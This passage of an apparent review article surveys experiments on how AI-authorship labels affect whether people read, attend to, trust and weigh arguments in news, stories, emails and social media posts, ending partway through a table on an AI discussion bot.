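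Order explains why a penalty might vanish, but not why the AI groups were more willing to continue than the group that read journalists' work. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that curiosity explains the difference. People may want another look at an article they have just rated when they learn, to their surprise, that a machine wrote it. The difference could also come from the texts, because the groups did not read the same ones. The journalists may have put the main facts in the opening lines, and ChatGPT's versions may have left more to find out after the cut. Equal scores for quality do not rule this out, since a complete summary and an intriguing opening can be equally well written. A group that read the AI excerpts without learning who wrote them would have helped to separate these explanations.

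*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested how much money and work people would actually give up to finish a story. In December 2024, 654 Americans began the same short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them beforehand that ChatGPT was the author and let the others believe it was Brown. Halfway through, they interrupted the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of transcription work they would do for it.

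The offers were binding. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the ending at that price. Readers had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them, because a low offer could not reduce the price and might leave them without the ending. The average offers in the two groups differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, less than 2% in both cases. Readers who saw the AI label also spent about 2% less time on the first half, again well within chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but fairly small effects on the offers.

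The participants who believed that ChatGPT was the author did think less of the story, so a missed label does not explain why their offers were unaffected. People can think less of a text and still want to read the rest. Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025) report a similar result for news in *AI in the newsroom*: AI authorship may have lowered trust but did not affect willingness to pay.

Abel and Johnson gave readers identical text with a label at the start, and the AI label made them neither more nor less willing to continue past the halfway point. This makes it less likely that AI authorship is attractive in itself, and more likely that the Swiss increase came from the surprise of a late disclosure or from differences between the texts. The comparison is loose because Abel and Johnson used fiction and the Swiss experiment used political news. Abel and Johnson also warn that their findings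 may not extend to the decision to begin a story. All their participants were paid to read the first half, including any who would otherwise have closed the page on seeing the word "ChatGPT".

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026) tested the effect of order more directly, though with pictures rather than text. In two experiments with 325 and 371 participants, researchers showed people Instagram profiles and disclosed the use of AI either early or late. Labelling images as AI-made or AI-enhanced reduced engagement compared with labelling them as human work. Late disclosure improved emotional engagement with AI-enhanced images but not with fully AI-generated ones, so it does not reliably remove the penalty. Viewers also take in a picture much faster than an article, so the results may not apply to text.

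### Clear labels and uncertain ones

The labels in the studies so far stated plainly that AI was involved, but platforms often only suspect it. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested whether a label expressing suspicion puts people off more than a definite one. Across two experiments, 760 people in China watched three short videos in a simulation of Bilibili or Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Under the title, some saw "Content generated by AI", some saw "Suspected AI, please verify", and others saw no label.

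Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I will refuse to accept some similar content on social media" on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, avoidance averaged 3.37 with no label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the uncertain one. In the second, the uncertain label raised avoidance to 4.45, compared with 3.23 with no label. The difference between the clear label and no label was not significant in either experiment.

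Gong and colleagues explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A realistic video looks genuine, but an uncertain label suggests it may not be. Checking takes effort, so scrolling on is the easiest way to end the discomfort. A clear label removes the doubt and lets the viewer adjust. Consistent with this, people who reported more discomfort also reported more avoidance. Uncertain labels caused more discomfort when they did not match the video's real origin, and when the video was not about AI, since viewers then had no reason to expect the label.

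The evidence that discomfort explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated their discomfort and their avoidance in the same questionnaire, and someone who disliked a video might have scored high on both. One of the discomfort statements also mentioned the label. The uncertain label, unlike the clear one, asked viewers to "please verify", and "Suspected AI" alone might have been less off-putting.

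Participants had to watch all three videos before saying what they would avoid in future. The results therefore concern their intentions towards similar content, and an experiment with written posts might find something different. The results still raise a practical problem for China's labelling rules. Gong and colleagues advise platforms to show a label only when they are confident enough to make a definite statement, but the rules sometimes require a notice that content is only suspected of being AI-made.

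The clear label's weak effect is more consistent with the Swiss and story experiments than with the American one. In all three cases where a plain statement of AI authorship did not deter people, they had seen at least part of the content before they answered, whereas the Americans had seen only a headline and a picture.

### What people say they would read

Surveys suggest a stronger aversion than most of these experiments do. In an early Swiss survey, fög (2023), a media research centre at the University of Zurich, found that people were least open to AI-written articles on hard news such as politics, and somewhat more open to them on weather, share prices and celebrities. According to the figures that Gilardi and colleagues cite, 29% of respondents said they would read news written entirely by AI, 55% news written with its help, and 84% news made without it.

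That survey is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release. When fög (2024) repeated the questions a year later, 23.8% of respondents said they were willing to read articles written wholly by AI, and 53.6% said the same of AI-assisted ones. Reported willingness had not risen, even though AI was more widely used and the models had improved.

More recent surveys cover related topics. The University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) takes its headline finding from that year's Science Barometer, a survey that also found that most people in Switzerland use AI. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026), it found that weekly use of chatbots for news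 had risen from 7% to 10%. About 44% of those users trusted AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources.

People who use chatbots for news do nearly the opposite of "AI;DR", because they read the AI's text and don't open the journalist's article. They are a minority who chose to ask for that text, so their behaviour doesn't show how they or anyone else would treat an AI-labelled article in a newspaper. Most of them did not say they trusted AI news, though, which does show that people can be uneasy about it and still read it.

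In the 2023 Swiss survey, the figures for wholly AI-written news and news made without AI differ by 55 percentage points. In the American experiment, the byline changed choices by 10 points, and in the story experiment the label made no detectable difference to what people would give up. These numbers are on different scales, so they don't show that actual aversion is a fifth as strong as stated aversion. Survey respondents could turn down AI news altogether, which participants in the American experiment could not. But the respondents were also judging a whole category, with no headline to interest them and nothing to lose by saying no.

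Abel and Johnson compared participants' stated preferences with their offers. After making their offers, 36.6% of participants said they valued human writing more and would have offered more for a human story, or less for an AI one. Yet within this group, those who thought they were reading ChatGPT's work offered about as much as those who thought they were reading Brown's. Many gave reasons of principle, such as the livelihood of human writers, and the researchers note that people might act on such principles more often in public than they did in a private survey. Posting "AI;DR" is a public act, so private offers may not reliably predict how people behave on a forum.

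### Clicks on real websites

There are no published field data on how an AI label changes the number of people who click on or read a text. The closest planned test is *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026), a trial registered in January on written answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The plan was to compare unlabelled human answers, unlabelled AI answers, and AI answers with one of three labels: "AI-generated", "AI-generated + manually revised", or "AI-generated" with references or supporting data. The outcomes include the share of users shown an answer who click on it.

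Comparing the unlabelled AI answers with those marked only "AI-generated" would isolate the effect of the label. The trial was due to end in April 2026, but the registry has no results. The registration cites an earlier finding that AI labels may cut click-through rates by 20% to 40%, but it doesn't identify the experiment, so the range is best treated as a planning assumption.

A larger trial is under way at a regional newspaper. Its registered plan, *AI in the Newsroom* (Brottrager, 2025), is to assign readers at random to articles by journalists, by AI or by both together, and to record clicks and reading time until August 2027. The design covers about 232,700 occasions on which a reader is offered an article. Some groups get AI articles with AI headlines, while others get AI articles with human-written headlines. However, the public entry does not mention labels. If readers don't learn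 who wrote each article, the trial will measure their response to AI writing rather than to being told that AI wrote it.

Newsrooms that already label their articles have mostly collected readers' opinions. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes disclosures on real stories, but readers answered a survey about whether the label made them more or less likely to trust the story they had just read. Anyone who left on seeing the label had no reason to answer. In an interview with the newsletter News Machines, Schori of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet said that readers accept AI summaries and text-to-speech but complain when a footnote says that AI partly generated an article. Those complaints show that some readers object, but only readers who reached the footnote could have complained about it.

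Two studies measured demand better but did not label any text. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's source. A label that people barely notice can't cause much skipping. This is another reason to doubt that results from an experiment with prominent bylines will apply to small print on a website.

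Campante, Durante and colleagues, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tracked visits to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung after making some of its readers more worried about AI-generated misinformation. Those readers trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, but their daily visits rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, the newspaper had also kept more of them as subscribers. Campante and colleagues suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable when unreliable material is common. If so, wariness of AI text may change where people read as well as how much.

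## Attention and source-checking while reading labelled text

Someone who opens a labelled text can still skip its arguments by skimming. A few researchers have looked for this in small experiments with eye-trackers and brain recordings, and most found no clear drop in attention after a short label. When they found extra attention, some of it went to who was behind the text rather than to its arguments.

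### What eye movements can show

Readers' eyes rest on a word or two for about a quarter of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next spot (a saccade). Long fixations tend to mean the reader is having difficulty with the words in view, while many saccades suggest searching or re-reading. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also with curiosity.

Extra reading time is ambiguous. Readers may reread a sentence to check it or because it confused them, or they may be distracted by wondering what the label meant. A memory test would help to tell these apart, since readers who checked the text should remember more of it than those who were distracted. Short reading times are also ambiguous, because people move quickly through text that bores them as well as text they find easy.

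### One line or a whole paragraph

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked people's eyes as they read news in a Dutch laboratory. Their other paper, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), covers trust and requests to see an article's source. The two papers are best counted as one experiment. Neither paper states that they share sessions, but the news articles, labels, exclusions and participants' ages match, and both quote the same remark from participant P3.

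Forty people from a research campus each read twelve short articles, half on politics and half on lifestyle. ChatGPT had lightly edited some and largely written the others, working from real news stories. The four articles in the first session had no labels. In the next two sessions, one group saw a single line above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other group saw a paragraph of about 60 words that described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers rotated the articles so that each appeared under all three conditions.

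| Average result | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time per article (seconds) | 53.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Saccades per article | 208 | 222 | 187 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Self-rated effort (out of 30) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Articles whose source readers asked to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Readers willing to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

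Readers spent significantly longer and made significantly more saccades on articles with a one-line label than on articles with a detailed one. Compared with no label, one-line labels significantly raised fixation time only for lifestyle articles, from 47.3 to 57.8 seconds, and the averages imply practically no change for political ones. Dividing fixation time by saccades gives about 0.26 seconds per fixation in every condition, so readers who saw one-line labels paused more often but not for longer. That looks more like searching or re-reading than trouble with particular words.

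Prajod and colleagues explain this with George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, in which people become curious when they notice something they don't know. The one-line label for edited articles described AI's role only as adding "an extra layer" to the editing, and P3 doubted that their mother would understand it. A reader who learns that AI was involved, but not how, may search the article for signs of it. Readers given the detailed label know how AI was used before they start the article.

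Some of the extra time, though, may have been spent reading the label, because the eye-tracker recorded the whole page. People read the unlabelled articles at about five words a second, so the one-line labels, at 12 or 22 words, would take two to four seconds. That is more than half of the average five-second increase over unlabelled articles. Reading the label can't explain the ten-second increase on lifestyle articles, or why people with one-line labels took longer than people whose label was a whole paragraph.

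By the same arithmetic, the detailed label looks less harmless. At the same speed, its 60 words would take about 12 seconds to read. Anyone who read the whole label and finished in 49.5 seconds had only about 38 seconds left for the article, compared with 53.5 when there was no label. People either skimmed the label or read the article faster. Six participants said that readers would probably skip such a long notice, as they do with cookie banners. Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed labels imposed no extra burden, but the label could also have made people read the article less closely, which would fit the same figures.

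Participants always read the unlabelled articles first, which complicates any comparison with the labelled ones. By the later sessions they may have been tired, or faster from practice. They were also reading some stories for a second time, because the twelve articles were based on only six stories. All of this could have shortened reading times in the labelled sessions, so the order may hide some of the one-line label's effect and exaggerate the drop in reading time with the detailed label.

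Comparing the two kinds of label avoids that problem, as Prajod and colleagues point out. But a different group saw each kind, with only about 15 people per group after exclusions, and some people read more slowly than others. The paper gives one combined average for the unlabelled session, so it doesn't show whether the one-line group was already slower before it saw any labels.

The researchers also told participants to read the label before the article. Six people still missed or ignored it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from every analysis. Four more lacked some eye-tracking data, which left 30. Excluding people who missed the label makes sense in a study of what a label does once someone has read it. The average effect would probably be smaller on a news site, where nobody tells readers to look at the label.

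### Asking to see the source

After each article, participants could use a token to see which story it came from. They believed tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save them. Prajod and colleagues intended token use as a sign of distrust, but it also measures engagement, since someone who has dismissed an article has little reason to check its source.

People asked to see the source more often when an article had a one-line or detailed label, but the increases were statistically significant only for some kinds of article. For political news, requests rose from 37% without a label to 54% with a detailed one. For lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had largely written, they rose from 18% without a label to 50% with a one-line label.

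Distrust does not explain all of this. Of the 34 people in the analysis, 22 said they spent a token because the topic interested them, while 19 mentioned trust and only four mentioned the use of AI. Readers also made more requests with one-line labels, but their trust did not fall. With detailed labels, trust fell significantly for lifestyle articles, and fewer people were willing to subscribe. Some of those readers may have been checking out of suspicion, though few gave AI as the reason.

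The fixed order of sessions is a bigger problem here than for the eye movements. People who think they have a limited number of tokens tend to save them for later, and the unlabelled articles came first. Eight participants said they had used a token because they had reached the last article. Four had used one just to see how the system worked, which would probably have raised requests in the first session instead. The study had no group that saw no labels in any session, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the labels.

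A token let participants see the original story's headline and the logo of the news organisation behind it, such as the BBC or CNN, but not the evidence for any claim. A reader reassured by a familiar logo is still judging the text by its source, though a better-known one. Readers who asked for the source were still interested after seeing the label, but they could have done so without examining the reasoning.

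### Social media posts in a Henan school

In June 2025, three months before China's labelling rules took effect, Chen, Lai and colleagues ran an eye-tracking experiment with 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026). The pupils looked at six short replies that an AI bot had written to social media posts and six news posts illustrated with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw simple labels, and the third saw more detailed ones, which for the images included a warning to "carefully discern".

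The paper's summary reports that simple labels increased attention to the bots, but pupils spent less total time looking at the bot material when it was labelled. They averaged 1.70 seconds without a label, 1.35 with a simple label and 1.17 with a detailed one. The claim of increased attention is based on heat maps and on the time pupils spent looking at the bot's account details. Attention to the replies themselves did not differ significantly between the groups. As with the tokens, the label seems to have made people look at who was speaking.

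For the news posts, looking time rose from 2.52 seconds without a label to 2.81 with a simple label, but fell to 2.26 with a detailed one. Reading time in the Dutch experiment followed the same pattern, longest with a short label and shortest with a long one. The news-post figures are weak support for this pattern because the labels described images rather than text, and the paper gives no significance tests for these totals.

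Looking less did not mean that pupils were dismissing what they saw. With the simple label, they spent about a fifth less time on the bot material but trusted the account more and were more willing to interact with it. They spent longer on the news posts but trusted them less. The label may have eased pupils' doubts about the bots while making them doubt the news.

### Brain activity

In *The nudging effect of AIGC labeling on users' perceptions of automated news*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2023) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while 32 students in Beijing read 80 short news items written by ChatGPT. Half of the items were factual and half were opinion, and half carried the label "This content was generated by AI". After each item, the students pressed a button to say whether they found it trustworthy. They trusted fewer of the labelled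 items than of the unlabelled ones. Prajod and colleagues cite the study as evidence that labels increase attention.

Liu and colleagues report that when students saw the label, their EEGs showed stronger activity in two frequency bands, the slow delta band, which the researchers link to mental fatigue, and the fast beta band, which they link to concentration. They conclude that the label made the students think harder and that the effort tired them. But boredom also tires people, so the delta result alone doesn't show that the students read more carefully.

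The beta result might bear on this question, but the paper's averages don't match its written description. According to the description, the label strengthened theta, alpha and beta activity for factual news. The averages show slightly weaker activity in all three bands for labelled factual news, and stronger activity only for labelled opinion pieces.

The EEG tests also seem to cover only half the students. When the same people take part in two conditions, the number of participants in the test is

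1 + F × (1 − η²) ÷ η²,

where F is the test statistic and η² is the reported effect size. For trust, Liu and colleagues report 18.489 and 0.374, which gives 32 people. For delta activity they report 17.590 and 0.540, which gives 16. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With so few people and an unresolved conflict in the results, the experiment adds little to the case that labels increase attention.

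The study by Liu and colleagues could have provided better evidence, because the students also answered 30 questions about details in the news items. The researchers used the scores only to exclude two inattentive people. Comparing memory for labelled and unlabelled items would have tested attention more directly than the brain recordings did.

### Would any label do the same?

The Dutch, Henan and Beijing experiments all compared an AI label with no label, but any new notice on a page might attract the eye. To address this, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people pictures of faces marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or nothing. Labelled faces drew more fixations, but shorter ones, and people spent no more time looking overall. An early brain response associated with noticing something unexpected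 was also stronger for labelled faces, whether or not the label was true. Some of the apparent reaction to AI may therefore be a reaction to seeing any label.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, made a similar comparison with text. Forty people read answers to health questions that were labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from AI or a human professional. Eye movements and pupil size varied with the label, so the stated source does seem to matter. They also varied with the actual source, so the writing itself had an effect too.

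### Whether a label switches attention off

Reading times did not fall sharply after a plain, short label in the Dutch experiment, as they should have if most readers stopped paying attention at the word "AI". The best evidence is still Abel and Johnson's much larger short-story experiment, in which the AI label made almost no difference to reading time. The only signs of reduced attention come from the long labels in the Netherlands and the bot replies in Henan, and both have other explanations.

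Averages could still hide a minority of readers who stop at the label. If a tenth of readers did so and the rest read for 11% longer, average reading time would stay the same. The experiments were also poorly suited to finding such people. Prajod and colleagues excluded participants who ignored the label, Liu and colleagues excluded those who remembered too little, and all the participants had agreed to read what the researchers gave them.

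People who keep reading after seeing an AI label are unlikely to pay less attention across the board. They may even look more closely at the text, especially when they learn from the label that AI was involved but not what it did. Eye-tracking can't show whether that extra attention goes to the argument unless researchers also compare how readers respond to strong and weak reasoning.

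## Tests of whether readers still weigh the argument

The most direct test of whether readers still weigh an argument is to compare the argument-quality effect, the difference in how readers respond to strong and weak arguments, across labels. Four experiments described here allow this comparison. In three of them, readers still distinguished strong arguments from weak ones under an AI label. The exception involved health claims that most readers could not have checked from the text.

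### How the test works

If R(argument, label) is the average change in readers' opinions, the test compares two argument-quality effects:

[R(strong, human label) − R(weak, human label)] − [R(strong, AI label) − R(weak, AI label)].

Statisticians call this difference an interaction. It is zero if readers mark every AI-labelled argument down by the same number of points. It is positive if the AI label narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments, and negative if the label widens it, which would mean that readers became more discriminating. The scores in this table are invented and show how many points readers move along an opinion scale.

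| What readers do on seeing an AI label (invented scores) | Strong argument | Weak argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| React as they would without it | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Mark every argument down by 3 points | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Ignore the argument | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Check the argument more closely | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| All move half as far as usual | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Half refuse to move at all, half react as usual | 6 | 2 | 4 |

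The last two rows have the same averages, but the readers behave differently. If every reader moves half as far, they may all have read the argument carefully and then discounted it, whereas if half of them don't move, that half may have skipped it. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove skipping unless individual scores also show a cluster of readers who didn't move. An unchanged gap is easier to interpret because it is unlikely if many readers have stopped considering what the text says.

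Researchers can also easily miss a real change in the gap. With the same participants, the margin of error for the difference between the two gaps is about twice that for the average gap, so measuring the difference as precisely takes about four times as many people.

Results on this test vary with how people approach a text. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* reports an experiment with advertising for a shower foam that prompted some participants to care about accuracy and others to care about connecting with people. The accuracy group rated features backed by strong arguments 2.6 points higher than features backed by weak ones. In the other group the gap was 1.9 points, about a quarter smaller.

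### Emails "Edited by ChatGPT"

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen applied the test to workplace email. Participants worked full-time in knowledge-based organisations in the UK, the US or Canada. Each read four exchanges set in a fictional London marketing agency, in which "Employee X" asked "Employee Y" for advice. Employee Y was sometimes reliable and sometimes not, and the advice was either strong (citing statistics or other data) or weak (giving only a personal opinion). People had written all the emails, but half of the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Before and after each exchange, participants estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely Employee X was to follow the advice.

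The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed data from 232. The ChatGPT label reduced the change in participants' estimates by about 7 points, while strong arguments increased it by about 19 and reliable senders by about 21. The label did not significantly alter the effect of argument quality (p = 0.50) or of the sender's reliability (p = 0.91). It seems to have reduced the change by a similar amount for strong and weak arguments, as in the second row of the invented table.

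The non-significant result doesn't rule out a fair amount of skipping. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the two gaps differ by about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the label could have shrunk the 19-point gap by as much as 7 points. A drop that large would occur if about a third of participants ignored the argument when they saw the label and the rest weighed it as usual. Given the results, it is very unlikely that most participants ignored it.

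The set-up also gave participants little chance to skip the advice. They had to read the emails, and the researchers removed 35 people who failed attention checks. The label came at the end, so participants read the advice before they learned about ChatGPT, at least in the first exchange. The label also said "edited", so Employee Y was still the author and responsible for the advice. Participants might have responded less well to an email marked "written by ChatGPT".

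The results are also harder to interpret because participants predicted what Employee X would do, rather than what they would do themselves. Someone who deletes AI-assisted emails unread could still predict that a colleague would act on good advice. The 7-point drop may reflect what participants believe other people think of ChatGPT. And because the strong emails contained data, a participant could have noticed the figures and raised the estimate without following the reasoning. The 19-point gap shows that people noticed what kind of support the advice had, which takes less effort than checking whether that support was good.

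An earlier experiment from the same department at the London School of Economics had a similar design and limits. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) had 199 people in the UK read dialogues about health, finance and politics and predict whether a character would be persuaded. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, on invented subjects such as the stomach drug Celunova, so nobody had an opinion beforehand. Some arguments used statistics and others told a personal story, and a pilot had found the statistical ones stronger. The stated source was an AI, an AI trained on specialist data, an average UK citizen or a human expert.

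In a study by Teigen and colleagues, health arguments scored 56 out of 100 for persuasiveness when attributed to an AI and 71 when attributed to an average citizen. The gap between statistical and narrative arguments did not depend significantly on the source for health or finance. It did for politics, but only because the specialist AI had a large gap, 74 against 47, while the other sources had no significant one. The politics result is therefore not a case of people ignoring arguments from a machine. With only about 25 people for each combination of source and argument, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the source on the gap for health or finance.

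### Spotting a bad argument

In *Label Over Logic?* (January 2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. One of these argued that fear of snakes had long saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label at all, and rated how logically accurate the comments were from 1 to 5.

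Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. The gaps in this table are approximate because every row uses that overall average.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments | Approximate gap from sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 1.4 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.3 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.3 |
| Human | 3.35 | 0.5 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.5 |

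People who saw the AI label were about as good at telling sound comments from fallacious ones as people who saw no label. Those who believed a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, were more likely to accept fallacious ones. They also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, and Nahar and colleagues suggest that they relied more on quick judgments. If so, the source heuristic in this experiment was trust in human writers rather than distrust of AI.

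The human label had a surprisingly large effect. It raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point, though many readers would presumably have assumed that a person wrote the unlabelled comments. A general preference for human authors doesn't explain this, because it would have raised the ratings of sound comments too. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to rely on the finding that ratings were similar with the AI label and with no label.

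Participants had also just read a short introduction to logical fallacies, and their only task was to rate the logic. The experiment therefore shows that an AI label doesn't stop people from judging an argument when someone asks them to, but not whether they would judge it on their own.

### True and false science posts

An experiment in China in spring 2024 had a very different result. 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of the Chinese social media platform Weibo, basing four on accurate information and four on rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared with or without a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

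On the five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. People rated true posts about 0.8 points above false ones without the label, but with it they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers could no longer tell true posts from false ones. This matches the "ignore the argument" row of the invented table, except that the label raised average credibility.

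The researchers suggest that people may see machines as objective, which would help a false claim that sounds factual, and also as cold, which would count against the careful explanation in a true post. But if readers think machines are objective, that should help true claims too. A simpler possibility is that many readers judged the labelled posts by the label and gave them all similar, fairly favourable scores. If so, the two-route theory of persuasion predicts that readers more interested in the topic would rely on the label less, but the experiment found no consistent sign of that.

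This result does not strictly contradict the email experiment, because an argument's strength is different from its truth. Participants in the email experiment could see whether Employee Y's advice came with data, but a reader who knows little about eye disease may be unable to tell that a confident post about it is wrong. The Chinese label also appeared above the text and attributed all of it to a machine, while the note in the email came after the advice and left a colleague in charge of it. Finally, the Chinese participants gave their own opinions instead of predicting someone else's.

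Nahar and colleagues' results help narrow this down. Their participants also gave their own opinions and saw labels that attributed the whole text to AI, yet they still rated the bad comments lower. Two of the remaining differences are that a fallacy is visible on the page and that participants were looking for it. The best guess is that an AI label has little effect on how people judge flaws they can see, but that they may rely on it instead of their own judgment when they can't check the facts. Relying on the source can be reasonable in that case, but in the Chinese experiment the label led people to believe more of what was false. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the same label on logical and factual errors in one experiment and running it in more than one country.

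### How strong an argument seems

Some experiments ask readers to rate an argument's strength but give every reader the same argument. In Germany, 1,029 people read a short argument that flu vaccination reduces a person's own risk. Medical experts had written it, but a note beneath it credited ChatGPT, the country's Standing Committee on Vaccination, or the two together. A fourth group saw no source. On a five-point scale, people rated the argument 0.40 points weaker when the note credited ChatGPT than when it credited the committee, and 0.22 points weaker than when they saw no source.

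Participants who thought the committee had used ChatGPT rated the argument 0.25 points weaker than those who thought the committee had worked alone. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of participants who thought the argument came from ChatGPT alone. But participants in Nahar and colleagues' study treated "human with AI assistance" much like "human". People may accept AI help with a stranger's comment more readily than with official medical advice.

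The German experiment had people rate the argument's strength, but it included no weak argument for comparison, so it can't show whether they skipped the argument or read it and gave it less weight. The difference in ratings between the committee and ChatGPT was larger among participants who trusted science more, but it did not detectably vary with trust in AI. Some of the 0.40-point difference is therefore probably credit for the committee rather than a penalty for ChatGPT.

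Ji and Zhang (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans?*, found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health myths seem less persuasive, whether AI or a person had written them. The penalty shrank when the quality of the argument was more prominent. Readers who had made up their minds on seeing the label would have had no reason to respond to this change. This suggests that at least some people judge by the label because it is the most noticeable thing about a text, and will consider the argument if something draws their attention to it.

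### Hearing the other side from a machine

People often dismiss arguments from political opponents, so the realistic alternative to an AI's argument may be a human one that they would ignore. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four experiments with about 2,100 people to test whether they would be more open to an argument from AI. Everyone read a message against their own position, with the same wording whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a human.

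In the first two experiments, the message was about universal healthcare. People thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either another participant in the study or a human expert. The difference from the expert was largest for persuasive intent, which people rated at 5.3 for ChatGPT and 6.5 for the expert.

The other two experiments measured openness itself. Participants were more receptive to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it and look for further information, when they thought it came from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, than from a social media influencer. In the gun control experiment, the stated source was either PaLM 2 (another Google model) or an advocacy group. The AI source again made people more receptive, and slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer").

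In Walsh's (2025) article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala explains that people tend to dismiss what an opponent says because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and only trying to win, but they don't assume this about AI. In the vaccination experiment, a statistical analysis linked participants' greater openness to their views of the source's bias, knowledge and motives. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who liked the message might also have thought better of its source.

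An influencer and an advocacy group are weak comparisons for ChatGPT, because both have obvious reasons to push a view. Lu and colleagues do not report how receptive people were to ChatGPT compared with the expert or with a message that had no named source. Their results show that people can be more receptive to AI than to a partisan, but not that an AI label makes people more open-minded.

Readers can also be open to a message without weighing its argument. In one experiment, all participants read one message, so the results can't show whether they would have rejected a weaker version. Someone who supports vaccines might be more receptive to a bad argument against them when it comes from a chatbot, because the chatbot seems neutral. Tormala warns in Walsh's article that people may respond this way whether or not the information is accurate. The results for the Chinese science posts suggest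 that this worry is justified, since the AI label made the false posts more believable.

Neutrality can also affect which sources people consult. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that 284 participants in a political fact-checking task with incentives preferred AI sources to partisans from the other side, and even to partisans from their own, though they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. Zoizner and colleagues' American participants, by contrast, were about as reluctant to read a fictitious AI news outlet as an outlet from the opposing side. One reason for the difference may be that people want accuracy when checking a fact for a reward, but also want other things when choosing something to read.

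The advantage depends on people continuing to see AI as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT became 28% less persuasive when researchers told people it was biased against their party. The advantage also does not appear everywhere. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* gives another reason to expect one: being corrected by a machine is less embarrassing than being corrected by a person. The chatbots reduced those beliefs, but despite people knowing they were talking to AI, not because of it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, presenting the AI as a human expert did not make it less persuasive, and the researchers credit the facts and evidence it supplied.

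### A labelled bot in a group discussion

A stricter test of engagement is whether people use a machine's argument in a conversation. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, put British participants in chatrooms of four or five for ten minutes to discuss whether doctors and hospitals should use AI. The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611.

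The researchers compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned, and posted it with a short explanation, beginning "Have you considered". In one group, the bot suggested that AI could spot rare symptoms that humans might miss. A participant agreed and added that AI would have much larger databases to draw on.

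Participants saw the bot as "Alex", sometimes with a description in brackets. The researchers then counted the distinct arguments in each group's discussion, leaving out the bot's own messages. These are the averages from the second experiment:

| Name shown to participants | Distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |
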